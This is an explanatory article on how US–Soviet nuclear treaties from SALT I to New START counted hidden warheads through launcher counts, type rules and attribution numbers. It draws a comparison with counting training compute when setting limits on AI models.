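# Counting rules and attribution conventions for limits on AI

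## What is a counting rule, and why does a limit need one?

A counting rule is an agreed rule for deciding which objects count against a limit, and for how much. The United States and the Soviet Union included such rules in their nuclear treaties because the warheads they most wanted to limit were hidden from the other side inside missiles. Governments that want to limit AI have a related difficulty, because they can count the computation that goes into a model much more easily than they can measure what the model can do.

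### The 1972 freeze

The first US–Soviet agreement to cap long-range nuclear missiles counted their launchers, which here meant fixed silos on land and tubes in submarines. The two sides left mobile launchers on land to later talks. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed this Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and together with a treaty on missile defenses it made up SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. For five years neither side could start building new fixed silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles, and both accepted ceilings on submarine launch tubes. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the frozen silo totals as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union.

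The full text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), does not contain the word "warhead". It allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles, on the understanding that a silo's dimensions would not grow by more than 10 to 15 percent.

That omission mattered because of the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, which is one of several warheads on a missile that can each hit a different target. The main rockets push a small maneuvering stage into space. That stage steers onto the path to one target, releases a warhead, adjusts its course and releases the next. One missile, launched from the same silo as before, can then threaten three or ten cities or silos instead of one.

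The American Minuteman force, for example, had 1,000 silos. Air Force Materiel Command notes that the early missiles carried one warhead each. In July 1975, according to the National Park Service's *The Next Generations*, the Air Force lowered the last of 550 Minuteman III missiles, each able to carry three warheads, into its silo. The other 450 silos held the single-warhead Minuteman II.

| | Minuteman launchers | Warheads |
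|---|---|---|
| Before the refit | 1,000 | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 |
| After the refit | 1,000 | (450 × 1) + (550 × 3) = 2,100 |
| Change | 0 | +1,100 |

Spaceline's *Minuteman III Fact Sheet* gives the same peak of 2,100. But the refit began before the freeze. The first 150 of the new missiles were in place in North Dakota by December 1971, according to Minot Daily News' *on alert for nearly 50 years* (2019), so at most 800 of the 1,100 extra warheads arrived after the signing, all of them legally.

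American officials knew this when they signed. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) put the gain at "about 2100 vs. 1100" reentry vehicles, though the lower figure is a little high for 1,000 single-warhead missiles. A private website reproduces the notes and attributes them to the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The notes presented the gain as a selling point, since the agreement interrupted Soviet programs and left the American MIRV program alone.

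Whether one counted launchers or warheads even changed which country was ahead. The Soviet Union had 2,358 launchers, counting silos and existing submarine tubes, while the United States had 1,710. But Kissinger's deputy Alexander Haig estimated that American missiles accounted for about 5,900 warheads and Soviet missiles for 3,700, in a letter cited in Kieninger (2016), *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. The American lead in warheads was temporary, because the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and, by Kieninger's account, then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

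### Why the negotiators counted silos

The United States and the Soviet Union counted launchers partly because they could see them. Under the Interim Agreement, each side relied on national technical means, its own satellites, radars and listening posts, and promised not to interfere with the other's. A satellite can photograph a silo during and after construction, but it can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. At a White House meeting on 17 July 1969, R. Jack Smith of the CIA reported general agreement that the United States could not verify a ban on MIRV deployment by its own means, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*.

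Kieninger describes a widely held assumption that satellites or radar could monitor a ban on *testing* MIRVs, whereas a ban on deploying them would need inspectors at the silos, which Moscow refused. A test ban had to come early, because once a country had tested enough to trust the technology, outsiders could no longer tell which of its missiles carried it. By June 1969 the United States had already flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles and had scheduled 21 more for the following year.

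The difficulty of verification explains why warheads made a poor unit, but not why there was no test ban, and accounts of that differ. In his 1983 Time essay *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger wrote that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a MIRV ban. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, calls that account "a bit disingenuous" in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), because the American conditions included inspections of Soviet air-defense sites and the dismantling of early-warning radars. The briefing notes describe two offers that could hardly have been reconciled. The Americans proposed to stop testing and deployment, with inspections, while the Soviets proposed to stop production and deployment, without them. Since the United States had tested and the Soviet Union had not, a test ban would have locked in the American lead, while the Soviet version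 would have let the Soviet Union test until it caught up. Krepon's reading seems the better one, which is that the White House wanted MIRVs and the difficulty of verification gave it a respectable reason to keep them.

### Four ways to count the same missiles

Later treaties did limit warheads. The parties agreed in advance on a convention that assigned a count to the hidden warheads based on something visible. Several such conventions are possible, and they give different counts.

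Under a type rule, once an owner has tested one object of a type with an ability, every object of that type counts as having it. Attribution assigns an agreed number to each object, such as ten warheads to a missile, regardless of what it carries. Actual-load counting uses what each object carries on a given day, and inspectors check it.

Suppose a country has ten missiles of one type, each in its own silo, and has flight-tested the type with three warheads. Four of the missiles carry three warheads each and the other six carry one each, so the true total is 18 warheads.

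| Rule | Result | What the other side has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher count | 10 launchers | How many silos there are |
| Type rule | 10 multiple-warhead missiles | Whether the type has ever flown with several warheads |
| Attribution, at three each | 30 warheads | How many missiles of the type there are |
| Actual-load counting | 18 warheads | What each missile carries today |

If the owner adds two warheads to each of the six lightly loaded missiles, the true total rises to 30, and only the actual-load count changes. Attribution already counted those warheads, so the owner gains nothing under the limit by adding them. But if the owner managed to fit five warheads on every missile, the true total would be 50 and the attributed total would still be 30. An attributed number is therefore safe only while something else, usually a restriction on testing, keeps the real load from exceeding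 it.

All of these rules have been used. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, had a type rule for MIRVs (Federation of American Scientists). The 1991 START treaty counted each missile as carrying a set number of warheads, while the 2010 New START treaty counted the actual reentry vehicles on each deployed missile (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). New START was in force until 5 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), though Russia had stayed out of parts of its verification system since 2023.

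### Three tests for a counted unit

Three questions help judge any unit that a limit counts, whether a missile silo or a number of computer operations. Can the other side check it? Does it track what the limit is meant to control? What does it lead the parties to build?

**Can the other side check it?** Silos were easy to check and warheads were hard. How easily a limit can be checked also depends on what else the agreement allows. In June 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the American delegation, was promoting a plan to halt nearly all new strategic weapons at once. R. Jack Smith told a Review Group meeting that month that such a plan would be the easiest kind to verify, because any test or deployment would be grounds for suspicion (Office of the Historian, *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*). Laurence Lynn of the National Security Council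 staff warned that if an agreement forbade everything, every ambiguous event would become alarming, and the side that saw it could not respond without breaking the agreement itself. A narrower limit is harder to verify, but it leaves each side more room to respond to such events.

**Does the counting rule track what the limit is for?** One purpose of SALT I was to make a surprise attack less attractive, but MIRVs broke the link between that purpose and the launcher count. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and an attacker needs one warhead to destroy one silo. Destroying all the enemy's missiles then uses up all of the attacker's own. With three warheads on every missile, the same attack takes 334 missiles and leaves 666 in reserve. If the attacker needs two warheads per silo, a single-warhead force cannot destroy every silo, while a three-warhead force can do it with 667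 missiles. Each side has 1,000 launchers in every case. Kissinger himself came to this view, writing in his Time essay that multiple warheads were making the SALT approach "obsolete", since even equal numbers of missiles and warheads would favor whoever struck first.

What a limit counts also affects what the parties build. Gerard Smith warned a meeting in July 1969 that when an agreement leaves some weapons uncovered, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels" and may fool yourself that you have accomplished something. Kissinger thought the diversion would suit the United States. He told senators in June 1972, after SALT I was signed, that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where he believed America had a significant advantage.

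The United States would very probably have refitted Minuteman with MIRVs even without SALT I. Lyndon Johnson had authorized the MIRV program in January 1965, partly to get through Soviet missile defenses, and the United States had stopped adding silos before the talks began. For Minuteman, these dates do not support Kieninger's conclusion that SALT I "spurred the arms race". A narrower criticism is better supported, which is that the freeze blocked new silos, the one form of buildup neither side could hide, but let both sides add warheads to existing missiles, which was cheaper. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* records James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, telling Nixon that SALT I had slowed the expansion of Soviet forces but that the Soviets could go on improving the weapons they had.

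The tests conflict because the units that are easiest to check tend to be large, physical and slow to change, while what people want to limit is often none of those. Under a counting rule, the parties agree to count something visible in place of the hidden quantity they want to limit. The rule works as long as the visible quantity still tracks the hidden one.

### What there is to count in an AI model

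The AI models behind today's chatbots are essentially very large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, a computer runs the model on an enormous body of text and has it predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the computer adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

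Post-training comes next. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can work through a long programming job. Inference is the use of the finished model. The amount of computation can vary here too, because a model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Using more computation in these ways to get better results is called inference-time scaling.

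The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. For the most common design, a rule of thumb puts pretraining at about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would then need

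6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one that follows 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much. The second answer may well be far better, even though the model's training compute is the same for both.

This puts training compute in much the same position as the silo. Some laws already attach duties to models above a compute threshold, a set number of training operations, but the capability behind a fixed count can change. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, reinforcement learning can add abilities out of proportion to the operations it adds, and computation at the time of use is not counted at all. A developer can let a model reason for longer by changing a setting, while the Air Force needed five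 years and construction crews at four bases to triple the load of 550 silos.

The comparison has one serious weakness, which is that a capability, unlike a warhead, is not a discrete object. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, which deals with military uses, liken AI to electricity and contrast it with "a discrete technology like submarines or blinding lasers". They still think states could control some uses if it is clear what is prohibited and there is a means of verification, and they list restricting computing hardware as one such means. They also note that the US–Soviet treaties could use complicated rules partly because only two countries had to agree on them.

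A more basic problem for counting than the number of parties is that a model's abilities have no true count for a convention to approximate. An inspector who looks under a missile's nose cone and finds three warheads has settled what the missile carries, and if the treaty attributed ten, everyone knows the size of the error. A model, by contrast, may fail a task with one set of instructions and pass with another, or pass once someone gives it better tools or more time. Two competent testers can report different abilities for the same model and both be right about what they saw. Any number that a treaty assigned to a model would therefore have to rest on an agreed way of testing.

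## How did SALT II count missiles whose warheads it could not see?

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, used a type rule to decide which missiles counted as equipped with MIRVs. A missile in a silo with a single warhead could count against the MIRV limits because others of its type had carried MIRVs in test flights.

Most of SALT II's counting rules are in the Agreed Statements and Common Understandings that the two leaders signed with the treaty, rather than in its short articles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) places them under the articles they explain.

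### From one test flight to every silo of a type

The type rule for MIRVs has three steps:

1. A missile counts as MIRVed if its type has flown with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles. It makes no difference if the type has also flown with only one.
2. A launcher counts as a MIRV launcher if it contains such a missile or has launched one.
3. Every other launcher of that type then counts too, except those that serve only for testing and training.

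If a country builds 100 silos to one design, then puts a MIRVed missile in one and older single-warhead missiles in the other 99, all 100 count as launchers of MIRVed missiles. Removing the MIRVed missile doesn't change the count, because a launcher stays in it until its owner dismantles or converts it under procedures both sides have agreed to. An older silo being rebuilt to hold MIRVed missiles counts from the stage of work that "first definitely indicates" the conversion.

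The negotiators also had to define "independently targetable", since some missiles release several warheads that all fall around one target. Their definition covers the computer-guided dispensers of the time and "other devices which may be developed in the future".

The Soviet Union did not want this rule at first. A November 1975 draft in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* gives both positions. The American text counted any missile whose booster type had flown even once with MIRVs. The Soviet text counted launchers "containing" MIRVed missiles, which was more accurate but impossible to check from outside. The Americans also proposed to count every launch tube on a class of submarines once any submarine in that class carried a MIRVed missile. The Soviet delegation rejected the American provisions.

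The final rule moved most of the checking from the silo to the test range, so the treaty also had to keep tests observable. Neither side could hide which missile went with which launcher during tests. A country could encrypt its telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends back in flight, but not where this impeded verification. Each side also promised not to put shelters over its silos that would block the other's view. Because a count of launchers would not otherwise have limited missiles, each side also promised to deploy only one missile per launcher, with no system for rapid reloading.

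### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The hardest case for the type rule was two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. An American intelligence estimate reproduced by The Black Vault put the number of launchers there in October 1972 at 120, all for the SS-11, an older missile without MIRVs. The analysts thought these missiles might be meant for targets in Europe.

By 1976 the two fields had 180 launchers, all of a type the Americans associated with the SS-19, a missile that could carry six warheads. Some held SS-19s and others held SS-11s. That September, Fred Iklé told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the United States had "no hard evidence on the mix". He also reported that Soviet negotiators had just made a concession by agreeing to count all launchers of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, the three new Soviet land-based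 missiles that had flown with MIRVs. But they wanted the two fields treated as a special case, saying that most of the launchers there held missiles without MIRVs.

If that was true, the type rule would overcount the two fields by at least 91 launchers. But an exception would have required the Americans either to trust the Soviet figure or to find a way to tell an SS-11 from an SS-19 under a closed silo door. The final treaty makes no exception and counts all ICBM launchers in the two areas against the MIRV ceilings.

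The negotiators found a better solution for launchers that either side built, converted or significantly altered after the treaty took effect. These launchers would need a distinguishing feature, visible from outside, that showed whether they were for MIRVed missiles. The rule did not apply to work already under way, so it could not have shown which of the existing silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk held MIRVed missiles.

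American silos posed a similar problem, because 450 of the 1,000 Minuteman silos still held the single-warhead Minuteman II. On a strict reading of "all launchers of that type", one could argue that all 1,000 should count as MIRVed. The treaty has no clause on the question, but the answer is in the data the two sides exchanged, included in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The United States listed 550 of its 1,054 ICBM launchers as MIRVed, exactly the number of Minuteman IIIs. The head of the Soviet delegation signed the agreed data base containing that figure, so Moscow accepted that the Minuteman II silos did not count as MIRVed.

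The documents give no reason for treating the two cases differently. The Soviets may have been able to tell the American silos apart, or thought they could, or they may have dropped the point as part of a larger bargain. In any case, satellites alone could not determine what counted as a "type", because that depended on what the two governments had agreed to list under the word.

### The ceilings

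According to the Federation of American Scientists, Gerald Ford and Brezhnev had settled two of the main numbers at Vladivostok in 1974: 2,400 missile launchers and bombers in all, of which 1,320 could be MIRVed systems. Carter's negotiators brought bombers with long-range cruise missiles under the 1,320 limit. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko discussing this idea with Carter. The treaty added two lower limits within the 1,320.

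| Ceiling | What counted against it | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | All ICBM and submarine missile launchers, heavy bombers, and long-range ballistic missiles carried on aircraft | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| 1,320 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 | 752 |
| 1,200 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,046 | 752 |
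| 820 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 608 |

The force totals are sums of the figures each side declared at the signing. MIRVed ballistic missiles on aircraft would also have counted against the 1,320 and 1,200 ceilings, but neither side had any. Because the ceilings were nested, a country could not exceed 820 MIRVed missiles on land by giving up submarines or bombers, but it could use the rest of its allowance in whatever mix it liked.

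Neither side was close to the MIRV ceilings, so these limited growth but required no cuts. They did make the conversion of existing launchers to MIRVed missiles show up in the count. Between 1 November 1978 and the signing seven and a half months later, the Soviet total of ICBM launchers stayed at 1,398, while the number counted as MIRVed rose from 576 to 608. Those 32 conversions would not have changed the count under SALT I, but under SALT II they would have used up 32 of the 820 places allowed for launchers of MIRVed ICBMs.

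### How many warheads on each missile

A type rule alone does not specify how many warheads a MIRVed missile carries. SALT II therefore froze each existing type of ICBM at the largest number of warheads it had carried in a test flight by 1 May 1979, which was four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. It capped all submarine missiles at fourteen, the number that the United States had tested on its Poseidon. A new type of ICBM could have up to ten.

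Minuteman III did not fit this scheme. The Air Force had flown it with seven warheads but had never deployed it with more than three, so the general rule would have let the United States more than double the load:

550 × 7 = 3,850 warheads, against 550 × 3 = 1,650.

The United States closed the gap of 2,200 warheads in a separate Common Understanding, by undertaking not to test or deploy the missile with more than three warheads during the treaty's term. The case is awkward for any rule based on tests, because a test shows how many warheads a missile can carry, and its owner may have good reasons to deploy fewer. The two sides kept the tested number on the list and added the lower limit separately.

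The negotiators also anticipated some ways around the caps. Suppose an SS-18 on a test flight released ten warheads, then turned toward another target and maneuvered as if to release an eleventh. The crew would have practiced releasing eleven warheads with only ten on board. SALT II prohibited this by counting the maneuvers for releasing a warhead, whether or not one was released.

A side could also have fitted more warheads on a missile by making them smaller, so the treaty barred each side from putting lighter warheads on an existing MIRVed ICBM than that type had already carried in tests. If an existing type of ICBM carried one warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight, which is the combined weight of the warheads, the mechanism that releases them and any decoys. A missile with one small warhead and a lot of unused capacity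 would have been easy to convert to carry several.

SALT II capped the number of launchers and the number of warheads on each missile, but it did not add up the warheads into a total for each side. Anyone who wanted that total had to multiply the launchers by the warheads per missile. START later did include such a total, using its own warhead numbers.

### When does a missile become a new type?

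Because so much depended on a missile's type, the treaty needed a test for when an improved missile became a new type. Each side could flight-test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be a light one, no heavier than the SS-19. Every other ICBM had to be a version of one that had been flight-tested by 1 May 1979.

A missile counted as new if it differed from earlier ones in the number of stages, in the type of fuel (liquid or solid) in any stage, or by more than 5 percent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. If an existing missile were 20 meters long and weighed 100 tonnes at launch, a version of 20.8 meters and 104 tonnes would count as the same type, but a version of 21.2 meters would count as new even if nothing else had changed.

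The baseline stayed fixed at the missiles of May 1979, so a country could not enlarge a missile by 5 percent, call it the old type, and then enlarge it by another 5 percent. The one permitted new type could vary more at first. Its dimensions became fixed, again within 5 percent, only after its twenty-fifth launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first. In the twelve launches leading up to that point, no measurement could vary by more than 10 percent.

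Removing warheads could make a missile more than 5 percent lighter, and under the definition alone it would then have counted as a forbidden new type. The negotiators wrote an exception for missiles with fewer warheads or decoys, including those that also carried less fuel as a result.

Outsiders could estimate all the measurements by photographing a missile or following its flight. The measurements did not include accuracy, so a country could fit a much better guidance system and still have the same type of missile, although accuracy matters about as much as the number of warheads in an attack on silos. The 5 percent margin also left room for argument about measurements, and the two governments later disagreed about whether the Soviet SS-25 was within it.

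### Telling look-alikes apart

SALT II treated airplanes differently because both countries used the same airframes for several jobs. Every airplane of a heavy bomber type counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences", which are features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's work. The other side had to be able to see these features with its satellites and other national technical means. The lack of a bomb bay might qualify, but a different coat of paint would not, because paint does not affect what the airplane can do.

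The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers to refuel other aircraft in flight, and it promised to give them such differences within six months of the treaty taking effect. The Tupolev-142, which hunted submarines, resembled the Tupolev-95 heavy bomber, but the two sides simply agreed to regard it in its current form as a different type, and recorded that this set no precedent.

For heavy bombers already in service, such as the American B-52, SALT II set a lower standard for distinguishing those with long-range cruise missiles from those without. Any externally visible difference was enough, probably because it would have been hard to show that an ordinary B-52 could not carry cruise missiles. The difference served as a label, and the other side had to rely on the owner to keep it accurate.

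The two sides never agreed on how to count the Soviet Tupolev-22M, which Americans called Backfire. The 1975 draft in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library contains an American proposal to list it as a heavy bomber, along with a plan to delete the reference. The final treaty leaves it out. Instead, two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that Backfire was a medium-range bomber and that the Soviet Union would not give it intercontinental range, even by refueling it in flight. He confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. According to Croker (2012), the uncounted bomber became one of the favorite arguments of the treaty's opponents. Their objection is understandable, because a promise about refueling is much harder to check than the number of airplanes.

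The negotiators resorted to a ban where no visible difference seemed likely to distinguish one missile from another. The Soviet SS-16, an ICBM, appeared to share parts with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that SALT II did not limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States sought to ban the SS-16 because the two missiles would have been very hard to tell apart once deployed.

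### Who paid for the over-counting, and what critics said

The type rule clearly succeeded in making MIRVs countable, because neither side had to know what was under any particular nose cone. The rule might count a missile as MIRVed when it wasn't, but it would not miss a MIRVed missile of a known type. For a government worried about hidden warheads, that assurance was worth some inaccuracy.

Nearly all of the inaccuracy worked against the Soviet Union. The American Presidency Project's text of the treaty describes all four Soviet missile types on the MIRV list as having flown both with a single warhead and with several, but mentions only MIRVs for the three American types. A Soviet SS-18 with one large warhead therefore counted the same under the ceiling as one with ten. Between these single-warhead missiles and the fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the Soviet Union may have been giving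 up a sizable number of places. If the two fields still held 120 SS-11s in 1979, their launchers made up about a fifth of the 608 that it declared as MIRVed ICBM launchers.

The rule did little immediate harm to the Soviet Union, however, because the Soviets still had 212 places left under the ceiling of 820. They could also simply replace the older missiles in those silos with MIRVed ones, which would not change the count. As an incentive, over-counting has the main drawback that it encourages owners to install the full load, since that load already counts against their limit. Moscow probably accepted the rule partly because it already intended to replace those missiles, though the American documents don't establish this. In his comment on Iklé's memo, Kissinger's adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt was surprised that the Soviets had changed their position at all, because he had expected them to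 hold out for concessions on cruise missiles.

The overall ceiling also required larger cuts from the Soviet side. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators that Moscow would have to dismantle about 300 missile launchers and bombers, while American programs "could go forward as planned". The figures at signing imply a Soviet cut of 254 and an American cut of 33, from 2,283. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that the United States had only about 2,150 systems deployed and could add some. The gap between the two American totals is probably due mostly to old bombers in storage, which the treaty counted.

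American critics objected more to what the treaty counted than to how it counted. Edward Rowny, a general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and came to oppose the treaty, argued in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that "launchers don't kill", whereas warheads do. He also thought the rule on encryption was nearly worthless. It protected only data relevant to the treaty's provisions, and by his account the Soviets then resisted adding provisions that would have extended it to more data.

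The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, in *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, did the multiplication that the treaty left undone. The Soviet Union could have 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each and fill its other 512 places with SS-19s carrying six:

(308 × 10) + (512 × 6) = 3,080 + 3,072 = 6,152 warheads.

Schlafly's arithmetic is right, and the text would have allowed more. If the Soviet Union had filled those 512 places with a new type carrying ten warheads each, the total would have been 8,200. She also suggested that both governments had kept the total out of the treaty because it was so alarming, but this is less convincing because the caps she multiplied are printed in the Agreed Statements.

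At two warheads per silo, a surprise attack on all 1,054 American ICBM launchers would take 2,108 warheads, about a third of what Schlafly's mix allowed. Vance told the senators that the agreement would slow the Soviet Union down, but he could not say it would prevent the Soviets from eventually being able to attack the Minuteman force. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, likewise judges that SALT II limited MIRVs "only moderately".

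Rowny's complaint is therefore fair about the level of the limits but less fair about the method. Unlike SALT I, SALT II did put a ceiling on warheads, though a very high one, because it capped both the launchers and the load on each missile. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* quotes Carter's defense, from a speech to Congress, that deeper cuts could only come after this treaty.

### A treaty that neither side ratified

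Carter sent the treaty to the Senate four days after signing it. On 3 January 1980, after Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, he asked the majority leader to delay the debate, and the Senate never voted. The Soviet Union did not ratify the treaty either.

Both governments nevertheless announced that they would keep to its terms as long as the other did. Carter's successor, Ronald Reagan, renewed the American promise in 1982. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he declared in 1984 and again in 1985 that the Soviet Union had violated its commitment, but he continued the policy of restraint until May 1986, when he announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that both countries honored the terms until that year. That overstates Soviet compliance if Reagan's charges were even partly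 right, though neither side openly abandoned the limits before then. Because the treaty never took effect, the Soviet Union was never legally required to make the cut to 2,250.

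## How did the START treaties assign warheads to missiles?

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Multiplying that number by the number of deployed missiles of each type, then adding the results, gave an overall warhead total, which SALT II had lacked. New START later dropped these fixed numbers for missiles.

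### One number for every missile of a type

The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* limits each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 of those warheads attributed to ballistic missiles. Each side had seven years to meet these limits. In September 1990, the United States had 10,563 warheads and the Soviet Union had 10,271, according to the official American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

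Those totals did not describe physical objects. The commentary explains that a "reentry vehicle" is the thing on the missile, while a "warhead" is a unit of account. Article III of the treaty sets out how to arrive at the number:

1. Count the deployed launchers of each type of missile.
2. Treat every one as holding a missile, even if the owner has taken the missile out.
3. Look up the type's number in a data base that both sides have signed.
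4. Multiply.

START I let the Soviet Union keep 154 of its SS-18s, half the force, and these counted as 154 × 10 = 1,540 warheads.

| Missile | Attributed warheads | What it had carried, or could carry |
|---|---|---|
| SS-18 (Soviet, in silos) | 10 | 10 in flight tests |
| Trident II (American, on submarines) | 8 | Up to 14, depending on the warhead |
| Minuteman III (American, in silos) | 3 | 7 in flight tests |
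| SS-N-18 (Soviet, on submarines) | 3 | 7 in an earlier version |
| SS-11 (Soviet, in silos) | 1 | 3 on some missiles, all falling around one target |

Most types of missile were assigned the largest number of warheads their owner had tested on them, but the two governments could agree on a different number. They kept Minuteman III at three, the limit the United States had accepted under SALT II. The SS-11 counted as having one warhead because its three could not be aimed separately, but this exception would not have covered a new missile of the same kind.

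START I prohibited each side from producing, testing or deploying a missile with more warheads than its attributed number. Inspectors could look at individual missiles, and they only needed to confirm that each carried no more warheads than the number in the data base, without establishing the exact load.

New types had no agreed number yet, so they took the largest number of warheads with which the owner had flight-tested them. As in SALT II, a maneuver for releasing a warhead counted as a release. But an owner could also test a large missile with one or two warheads, obtain a low number, and keep the spare capacity for later. The negotiators dealt with this by setting a minimum, the "40 percent rule": take 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight, divide by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, and round down. The commentary's example is a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100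 kilograms and a warhead of 100 kilograms:

(0.40 × 1,100) ÷ 100 = 4.4, so at least 4 warheads.

The Soviet Union demanded the 40 percent figure. Warheads make up about half the throw-weight of modern missiles, but some Soviet designs were less efficient, and Moscow did not want the formula to count more warheads than those missiles could carry.

Because START I assumed that every launcher was full, it later counted warheads that were not there. The United States converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left in place the missile compartments that START I required it to cut out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), each submarine still counted as carrying 24 Trident missiles with eight warheads apiece, so the four submarines added 4 × 24 × 8 = 768 warheads to the count while carrying no nuclear missiles.

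### Taking warheads off, and putting them back

Removing warheads from a missile that can carry more is called downloading. It is cheaper than scrapping missiles, and it leaves a force that is harder to destroy in a surprise attack, because the same number of warheads is spread across more missiles. But the owner can later put the warheads back, which is called uploading. Because the missiles, silos and crews remain, uploading can take months, while building a new force would take years.

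START I therefore limited the credit for downloading. Neither side could subtract more than 1,250 warheads in total at any one time. The United States could use this allowance for Minuteman III and two other existing types. Taking two warheads off each of 500 Minuteman IIIs, for instance, would have used 1,000 of the 1,250. For the other two types, the reduction could not exceed 500 warheads altogether or four on any one missile. Neither side could claim credit for downloading new types of missile.

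Other rules made the lower warhead loads easier to check and harder to reverse. Missiles of one type with different attributed numbers could not share a base, so a country could not tell inspectors who found too many warheads on a missile that they had opened one of the full ones. A country that reduced a type of ICBM to six warheads could not then introduce a new ICBM with more than six, though Minuteman III was exempt from this rule. A country that removed more than two warheads from a missile, or any from a Minuteman III, had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one.

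The Soviet SS-N-18 missile shows how much the Americans worried about uploading. In 1987 the two governments had counted each missile as carrying seven warheads. In late 1990 Soviet officials reported that they had reduced all of these missiles to three warheads, and asked for the treaty to use the lower number. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze gave written assurances that the Soviet Union had destroyed all its seven-warhead front ends and that the new ones could not physically hold more than three. The United States accepted the lower number, but counted the four warheads removed from each missile against the Soviet allowance of 1,250.

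The platform rule was weaker than it sounds because, according to the commentary, the negotiators never defined "reentry vehicle platform", each side could decide for itself what to destroy, and nobody would verify the destruction. The numerical caps probably mattered more, because they limited how many warheads a country could put back on its missiles even if the platform rule failed.

### Two treaties that tried something else

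START II, which Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles because they made a surprise attack more attractive. The ban still relied on downloading, since Russia could have kept up to 105 of its six-warhead SS-19s by removing five warheads from each. The treaty never took effect. Russia's parliament made its approval conditional on the 1972 treaty on missile defenses staying in force, and Russia declared START II dead in June 2002, the day after the United States left the 1972 treaty.

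The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 but had no counting rules, so each government decided for itself which warheads counted. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States included bomber weapons stored near the aircraft, while Russia excluded bomber weapons because none were loaded on the aircraft. The treaty also had no inspections, so the two countries could have declared equal totals while having quite different forces.

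### Why New START counted the real load

By 2009 the fixed numbers had drifted a long way from the forces they were supposed to describe. Pifer (2010), in *New START*, gives the figures from the last data exchange under START I, along with estimates of what the two countries really had deployed:

| | Attributed under START I | Actually deployed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | more than 5,900 | about 2,200 |
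| Russia | almost 3,900 | 2,600 to 2,700 |

The rule overstated the US total by roughly 3,700 warheads and the Russian total by roughly 1,200, so the United States had more to gain from changing it. Its main concern was Trident II. The Navy was putting different numbers of warheads on different missiles, so no single number per missile would have been accurate for all of them. Counting eight on every Trident would have used up most of a low ceiling with warheads the missiles did not carry.

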